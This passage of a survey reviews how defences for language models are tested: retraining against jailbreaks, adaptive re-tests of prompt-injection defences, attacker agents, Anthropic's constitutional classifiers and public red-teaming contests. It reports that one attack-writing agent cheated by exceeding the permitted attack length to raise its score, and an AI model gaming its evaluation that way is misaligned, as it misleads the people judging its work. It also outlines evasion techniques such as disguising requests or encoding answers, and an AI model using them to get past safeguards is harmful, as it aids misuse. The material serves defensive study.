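The update can also weaken the defence. An attacker who knows that the defence learns from incoming material can feed it misleading examples, and the model may forget what it learned earlier. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a classifier trained against the overall attack got 69.7% of pictures right under that attack. Further training on only a new, pixel-shifting attack cut this to 45.45%, a drop that retesting on the new attack alone would have missed. Adding a penalty during training reduced the forgetting and also improved accuracy on attacks still held out.

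Peng and colleagues ran the recovery experiment on jailbreaks. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, which the researchers used to retrain the filter that screens prompts. On average across three protected models, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for the variants.

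Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.3% when the filter was retrained with all 1,000. Another defence, which searched prompts for telltale patterns of characters, did nearly as well on the same strategies but much worse on the variants. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. The increase might be larger on other harmless queries, because those used in training came from the same collection as those in the test.

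The experiment began with a known jailbreak, but in practice somebody has to notice it first. Piet and colleagues tried to do without human help by retraining their detector every week on its own past classifications. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. The method works while attacks change gradually, because the detector still labels most of the new ones correctly. But it labels a completely new attack as harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label.

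Their remedy was a second program that extracts the suspected jailbreak from a suspicious prompt, attaches it to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model then answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of working jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did. But it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed, so it may be more useful for alerting staff than for blocking prompts.

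*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guard model in a live product from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, and needs about two hours of human work. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, and the company's staff choose which threats count as new.

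The process starts only after staff have confirmed a threat and gathered at least 30 examples. The 16 to 24 hours therefore seem to leave out the time before anyone noticed the attack. The delay can be longer for *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a guard that searches for newly published collections of jailbreaks at an interval the operator sets, such as a week or a month. These searches also miss any attack that its inventor keeps private.

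### When one success is enough

A defence that recovers only after an attack first succeeds may be too late to prevent the harm. If a model has given somebody working instructions for a weapon, that person still has them even if the defence blocks the same jailbreak the next day.

Peng and colleagues accept this for cases where a single answer can cause great harm, and say that rapid response alone may be inadequate there. But they argue that many kinds of misuse take longer. A fraudster may need a jailbreak that keeps working for weeks, and even a dangerous project may take a long series of questions, which gives the defender time to step in. The first person to find a jailbreak may also be a researcher, or somebody who only wants the model to swear. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks make the defender more likely to hear about one early. Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from their own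 tests, research papers, security forums and customers.

The reply is convincing for misuse that depends on volume, but with such misuse, detection time matters as much as repair time. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a day with a new jailbreak and half succeed. If the defender takes a day to notice and a day to retrain, 200 attempts succeed before the fix. Cutting the retraining to an hour still leaves about 104 successes. None of these experiments measured the time from the first successful attack to the fix, which is the figure an operator would most want.

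When a single answer is enough to cause harm, fast repair cannot make up for a weak initial defence. Under the 2024 definition, the limit on early damage, $\delta_u$, would have to be as strict as the limit for known attacks, $\delta_k$. The recovery condition would then be redundant, because the defence would already have to stop a new attack when it first appears.

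## Twelve language-model defences re-tested with tailored attacks

A held-out attack is new to the defence's builder, but its inventor did not design it for that defence. Researchers who re-test published defences read how each one works, look for its weak point and design an attack to exploit it.

### Thirteen defences broken in 2020

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two others, re-tested thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers. Each had passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference and illustrated a distinct idea. The researchers reported on every defence they initially selected, not only those that failed. All thirteen protected less than their builders claimed, and most gave no extra protection.

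Almost none of the defences published around 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, but nearly all of those published by 2020 had. Many builders, however, reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others chose the wrong score for the attack program to raise as it changed the picture. If a high score does not reliably mean a wrong answer, even a perfect search can fail.

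The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the builders had tried. A complicated defence often depends on one or two parts, and an attacker can target those. But no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### The 2025 re-test

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models, re-testing twelve defences with tailored attacks. The team included Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They complained that language-model defences were being tested less well than image-classifier defences had been a decade earlier, because builders relied on lists of old attacks or ran standard attack programs unchanged.

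They chose twelve recent defences to cover a wide range of techniques. This was not a random sample, so the results cannot show what share of all defences would fail. The twelve were of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds wording tuned against known jailbreaks.
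- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor look for attacks in the text going into or out of the model.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the key does not come back. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions probably came from the outside material.

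Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the response, and keeping and revising the promising attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose which word fragments to swap, but they are unreliable on text, and the team used them only against RPO. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for higher scores. In guided search, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case. In the fourth method, people competed in a contest to write attacks. For each defence, the team picked the methods that seemed most likely to work.

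Reinforcement-learning attacks beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested and RPO in 98% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, but guided search raised it to 96%. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while guided search succeeded at least 95% of the time.

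The table gives fuller results for agents running Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini for comparison. All figures are percentages except the median number of queries, which covers only successful searches.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 |
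| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 |

The 1% figure exaggerates how much protection spotlighting lost under tailored attacks. It comes from adding spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model on which the fixed attack already succeeded only 5% of the time without spotlighting. On Gemini, spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it did little there even against the fixed attack.

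The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether a defence helped. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and 47% with spotlighting, which did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences add no robustness. Their results on the other three models fit that claim, but spotlighting does seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

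PIGuard blocked attacks best among the filters, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Protect AI's detector reduced ordinary work just as much and still let 90% of the searches succeed. The filters' false alarms are hard to avoid because many successful attacks looked like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notices. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's advantage would last if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

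The attacker also had more help than most real attackers would get, because the search received each filter's confidence score. Without such scores, Ma and colleagues got past PIGuard only 28% of the time, though on an older model and with far fewer attempts. Knowing the design also helped against MELON. On the open model Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

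### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Entrants wrote text to be planted in the outside material the agent read, then watched what the agent did with it. They did not know which defence was in place, if any. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length, to encourage entrants to keep refining attacks that already worked.

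Entrants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that this compares a crowd of up to several hundred people with a single run of a program whose results vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The result is a good reason to invite many people to test a defence, but weak evidence that an individual expert is better than a program.

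The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the defences, because it also depends on how entrants behaved. They chose how much effort to put into each challenge, and those trying to shorten a working attack could submit many failures or many near-copies. MELON seemed to cut the share from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini. Spotlighting seemed to raise it from 28.8% to 43.7% for another, though it probably did not make attacks easier.

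### Errors by automatic graders

A search may need hundreds of scores to find one attack, so a program usually has to provide them. The attacker may then learn to get a high score without producing a working attack. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker choose both the phrase StruQ should stop the model from producing and the surrounding text, it learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue repetition, so this raised the score without revealing a weakness in StruQ. The team therefore checked all its reported attacks by hand.

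AgentDojo judges success without a language model by checking what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email. Its checks still gave wrong results for some contest entries, and human judges had to settle appeals.

Grading errors matter most when a defence is good. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 50% becomes 50.5%, but a true rate of 0.5% becomes about 1.5%. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which OpenAI replayed attacks from a 2025 contest against its model GPT-5.6. The grader recorded only one success, and a person who inspected it found that the attack had failed.

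### How much may the attacker spend?

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but only if breaking it is beyond current technology. They don't consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

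This standard is open to a reasonable objection. Many attackers want easy money and will move on if an attack takes too long, and repeated attempts give the operator more chances to notice. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, as one layer among several.

The researchers' own query counts settle some of the dispute. On Gemini, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 13 to 14, so both would fail even if judged only on how much harder they made attacks. PIGuard raised the median to 46 and stopped 29% of the searches. That is an obstacle, though an attacker with an ordinary account could probably send 46 queries in an afternoon. The research organisation FAR.AI now measures robustness directly, as the effort needed to break a defence.

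A low success rate for single attempts can also be misleading, because attackers can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, which the single-attempt average does not show.

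The appropriate attack budget depends on what the builder claims. A builder who says a defence prevents prompt injection should expect it to be tested with a large budget. An operator choosing between two imperfect filters needs to know how much each would slow the attackers the operator is likely to face.

### AI agents that design the attacks

Ma and colleagues called the 2025 re-test a valuable worst-case test, but pointed out that people had helped to generate many of the attacks, which makes the work hard to repeat or extend. AI agents could solve this problem if they can tailor attacks to each defence without human help, which Tramèr and his co-authors thought impossible in 2020.

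AI agents had mixed results in early attempts to break defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had agents attack image defences without help. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 37% of those from real research. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, coding assistants read the code of three defences against prompt injection, including Data Sentinel and MELON. They worked out the hidden prompts and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

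*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. The agents started with a library of 33 published methods and spent about a hundred experiments improving on them. Their best algorithm made the largest version of MetaSecAlign print a chosen word on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed the algorithm on unrelated models, using random strings as targets.

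Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library. The agents also cheated. One that had run out of real improvements exceeded the permitted attack length and tried many random starting points, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out requests. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least survive attacks by such agents.

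These algorithms need the target model's gradients, which outsiders cannot get for most commercial models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that a standard gradient attack succeeded 24.1% of the time on a small open model, compared with 45.2% for guided search. Attacks they prepared on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so limited access still protects a commercial model to some extent.

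OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, by having it compete against various models that were learning to resist it. When OpenAI replayed scenarios from the 2025 contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell below 4%. This is a strong result, but OpenAI built both the attacker and the defender, and an attacker that GPT-5.6 had not trained against might succeed more often. On attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

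In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts per scenario between them. Each attack tried to make the model take a specific action unrelated to the user's request, and a program counted a success only if the details of the action matched the goal almost exactly. The actions were mostly harmless, so the test measured whether the model obeyed planted instructions rather than whether it recognised danger.

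Testing with only weaker attackers would have overstated Gemini 4 Argon's robustness. The model resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on any of three weaker Gemini models and had 150 attempts. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and 66 after all 320.

The attackers also did better when they could build on earlier scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34% of scenarios when they had a fixed stock of strategies, but in only 5% when they started with none and saved successful ones for later scenarios. An evaluator who changes the scenarios but resets the attacker each time may therefore greatly overestimate how well a defence works. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around its models, so the Gemini figures do not measure the security of Google's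 finished products.

Agents can now automate much of the work that the 2020 study reserved for people, but they still build largely on attacks that people invented.

### Defences that have held up so far

Nasr and colleagues left out a promising group of defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent makes its plan before it reads any outside material. A planted instruction cannot add a step to the plan, so the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. But an agent cannot plan everything in advance if, for instance, the user asks it to follow instructions in an email. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

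Progent, the tool-limiting defence that held up against Ma and colleagues' revised attacks, also did well in a small test by another outside team. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut a fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% on a small open model, and that an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one hand-written template for the tailored attack, so a thorough search for attacks might succeed more often. Rules enforced by ordinary software may be harder to beat than a model's judgement, because the software can still block an action after an attacker has persuaded the model to take it.

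*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results. An AI attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups, revising its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works well for a known secret because the program can be given what to look for, but harmful advice is much harder to recognise.

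Training may still work better than MetaSecAlign's results suggest. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 94.0% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD, a newer training method. In the same tests, a simpler attack labelled "basic adaptive" succeeded 5.5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, less than the fixed attack's 28.9%. A builder who ran only the simpler attack could have claimed to pass an adaptive test. SecOPD passed a much harder adaptive test, but its own builders ran it, and the builders of nearly all the defences broken in 2020 had also run their own adaptive tests.

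## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: robustness weighed against refusals and computing cost

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of a defence meant to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has also published figures for the defence's refusals and computation, drawbacks that GARD left to its evaluator's judgement.

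In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most of the harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who cannot judge the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If a weaker jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all the details is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues took the 60% from their most successful tester and called their version of this calculation illustrative. Real steps vary in difficulty, and someone might find the missing steps in a textbook.

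### How the classifiers work

A constitutional classifier is a language model retrained to judge whether text is harmful. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Other programs translate, reword and disguise these examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker generates more. The classifiers are trained on all these examples and on a stock of harmless text. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

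In the original design, an input classifier checks the user's message and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. After each word or word fragment, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore see text immediately instead of waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

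### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers against checklists drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer earned at least half the points of an average unguarded answer, and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten.

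None of the 113 reports answered more than five questions in full detail, though nine answered more than six in half the detail. Many of the best reports exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by producing very long answers that gained points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think such answers are much less useful than their scores suggest.

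One report did seem to succeed completely. A software fault had let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues blamed the fault rather than the classifier, which is fair when judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have benefited.

The prototype was far from practical. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, and it needed a lot of computing power because each classifier was a retrained copy of the model it guarded.

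### The revised version and the public challenge

For the revised version, Anthropic trained smaller models as classifiers, lengthened the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. It also narrowed the forbidden subjects to chemical weapons. On a set of machine-written jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The 4.4% figure is probably too low, because the test was static and the researchers had also used their jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds.

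In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), updated during the challenge, reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days and shared $55,000. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second required its inventor to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions.

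Entrants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be weapon maker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses.

### Cheaper classifiers that see both sides

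In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found further weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text to get past the input classifier. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not interpret because it never saw the question. Such disguises make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that damage the answers less.

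The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost by having a cheap first stage check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the large classifier. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the whole system costs

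$$c_1+f$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage and $f$ is the share of traffic it passes on. In the two-stage version, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the large classifier, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. That gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units.

The final version uses a probe as its first stage. The probe is a weighted sum of internal signals that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, which brings total computation to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the large classifier 0.45. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

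### What the published figures measure

| Version | Hours of outside testing | Testers | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,700 | 183 | 0 | About 44% in total | High |
| Revised version, public challenge in 2025 | About 3,700 | 339 | 1, plus 1 borderline | 0.38 percentage points added | 23.7% |
| Final version, 2026 | About 1,700 | Not stated | 0 | 0.05% flagged | About 1% |

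To estimate the hours spent testing the prototype, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted those in which each tester was active, and adjusted the total using testers' own reports. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that this could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues counted five-minute periods in the same way. Their testers made about 114 attempts an hour, so some presumably used programs to send them, which makes those hours hard to compare with time spent typing attempts by hand.

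Anthropic also counted testers differently in the prototype test and the public challenge. The 183 prototype testers are those who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The public challenge's figure of 339 equals the number of people who passed the first question, so it seems to leave out everyone who failed it.

The refusal figures also measure different things. The prototype refused 44% of all traffic. The 0.38 figure is the percentage-point increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The final version flagged 0.05% of single queries during a month in which it scored real traffic without blocking anything. If a typical conversation contained five queries, flagging 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations.

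The refusal rate also depends on the range of forbidden subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the full range of weapons that the prototype covered, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is the fairer figure to compare with the prototype's 44%, and it is still far lower.

In its announcement of the 2026 version, Anthropic described the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the original design with newer training and measured a refusal rate of 0.073% on live traffic. The final version's rate is about a third lower than that.

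Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% increase in computation from a sample of real traffic, relative to running Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. The 1% figure is relative to Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model, so any classifier would add a smaller percentage. Most of the reduction still comes from more efficient classifiers, since the final version needs only 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt original.

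The bounty rules and rewards also differed. The prototype's testers could revise a report once after feedback, while entrants in the public challenge could consult the grader repeatedly. The table shows that nobody broke the prototype, but because its attackers had less feedback, this doesn't establish that it was stronger than the revised version. It may well have been, given how much it refused.

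### A fairer comparison, with few successes to count

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions more closely. They set the thresholds of the rebuilt original and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Matching the refusal rates makes it easier to attribute a difference in successful attacks to the design. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

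| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Answering all eight | Computation, original = 100 | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

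The computing savings are large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is much less certain. If the final version were only as robust as the rebuilt original, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. On the same assumption, a test of that length would find no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but a few skilled testers probably account for most successes, which makes the uncertainty greater.

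Anthropic made the later tests easier for attackers, which is one reason to be more optimistic. It gave attackers sample questions with the grading checklists and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also replaced four of the eight target questions, which could have made the task easier or harder.

A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Testers in the programme for the two-stage version found none in 569,000 attempts. Experts working outside the programme did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable expert result for the final version.

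### Who gets the false refusals

A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, which most users would never notice, but the refusals are spread unevenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the false refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system wrongly refused 5% of those queries.

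Similar complaints continued with later models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, redirects some biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of questions that trigger this "sometimes comically" broad. An answer from a weaker model is better than none, but a count of outright refusals could leave out these redirected questions.

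### Expert time in the UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings draw on two years of testing.

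For two systems released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

That comparison involves one attack on each system, and the institute does not name the systems or their developers. The testers broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the later system, so the 10 minutes mainly shows that a known attack still worked. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. On the other hand, the experts gain experience with every system they break, so seven hours of their work may represent more effort now than it would have earlier.

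Xander Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, also treats time as a rough measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that breaking the same model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a difference that a single figure for the model's safeguards would hide. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Davies attributes the progress in safeguards mostly to targeted work by companies, such as adding classifiers, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

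In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that an automated method had also produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A defence that experts can break in a day may still be worth having. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, and it argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay easy, widespread misuse and give governments time to prepare. This argument depends on the delay being long enough for governments to act, and the hours experts need to break a defence do not measure that delay. The argument also does not apply to models with public weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

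### Who controls the test

Anthropic chose the questions and rewards for its bounty programmes and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. In the public challenge, it classed one of the four complete passes as a universal jailbreak and another as a borderline case. Those decisions may have been right, but outsiders cannot check them without seeing the jailbreaks. Companies that sponsor attack contests can have a similar influence.

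The government tests also depend on the developers. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says it relied on in-depth access from both. A company that disliked the results could presumably withdraw that access, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful, though there is no evidence that it has softened a finding. Because the published comparisons are anonymous, customers cannot use them to choose the safer product.

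Working closely with testers still has strong practical advantages. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, unreleased classifiers, documents on their design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. The institutes also received versions of Claude with no safeguards, which let them develop an attack in stages and check how much disguising a request had damaged the answers. OpenAI likewise gave the British institute prototype safeguards and models with some protections removed. An outsider with an ordinary account would have none of this, and might lose the account after a few blocked requests.

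Through this cooperation, the government testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A completely independent tester could have published a failing grade, but would have had more difficulty finding that weakness before release. Publishing the details of such an attack would also have helped people who wanted to use it.

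Anthropic has published some unfavourable results, including the four universal jailbreaks against its rebuilt original design and the experts' success against the two-stage version. This makes its favourable results more believable, but does not show whether other tests went unpublished.

Anthropic published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers against computer hacking should and should not prevent, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Outside testers can use the list as their threat model. However, Anthropic is proposing the scale for judging attacks on its own product, although it is developing that scale with partners.

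Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's technical report on those models with the company's earlier reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and verifiable the reports were, but did not test the models.

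## Gray Swan's contests: new scenarios released week by week

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, invites the public to attack many companies' models in the same contest, whereas Anthropic's bounty programmes tested one company's defence. Readers can therefore compare the models' scores. Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024 and paid entrants over $1 million, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of test results.

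Entrants choose a scenario and an anonymised model, then try to make the model do one specified harmful thing. Gray Swan calls a success a break. It releases new scenarios during the contest, so neither the entrants nor the models' developers can prepare for all of them. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, contests are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known static attacks.

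### The agent contest of 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that entrants attacked 22 models, some not yet on the market, in 44 scenarios released in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave an agent a job, rules and simulated tools. In one, the agent looked after medical records, and entrants had to make it reveal another patient's records. In another, the agent managed a calendar, and entrants had to make it delete all the user's appointments for the year by planting text in a list of local events.

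Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed on every goal at least once. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. In a direct attack, the entrant is the user. In an indirect attack, the entrant plants a prompt injection in outside material.

| Goal | Indirect | Direct | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a forbidden action | 36.8 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
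| Leak confidential information | 29.8 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| Produce forbidden content | 15.9 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | – | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| All goals | 27.1 | 5.7 | 12.7 |

Planted text worked nearly five times as often as a direct request. Some of that difference may come from the attack goals, since each published example scenario was set up for only one of the two routes. The paper calculates these rates per user session, and a session presumably contained several attempts. Per attempt, the overall success rate was only 3.4% (62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts).

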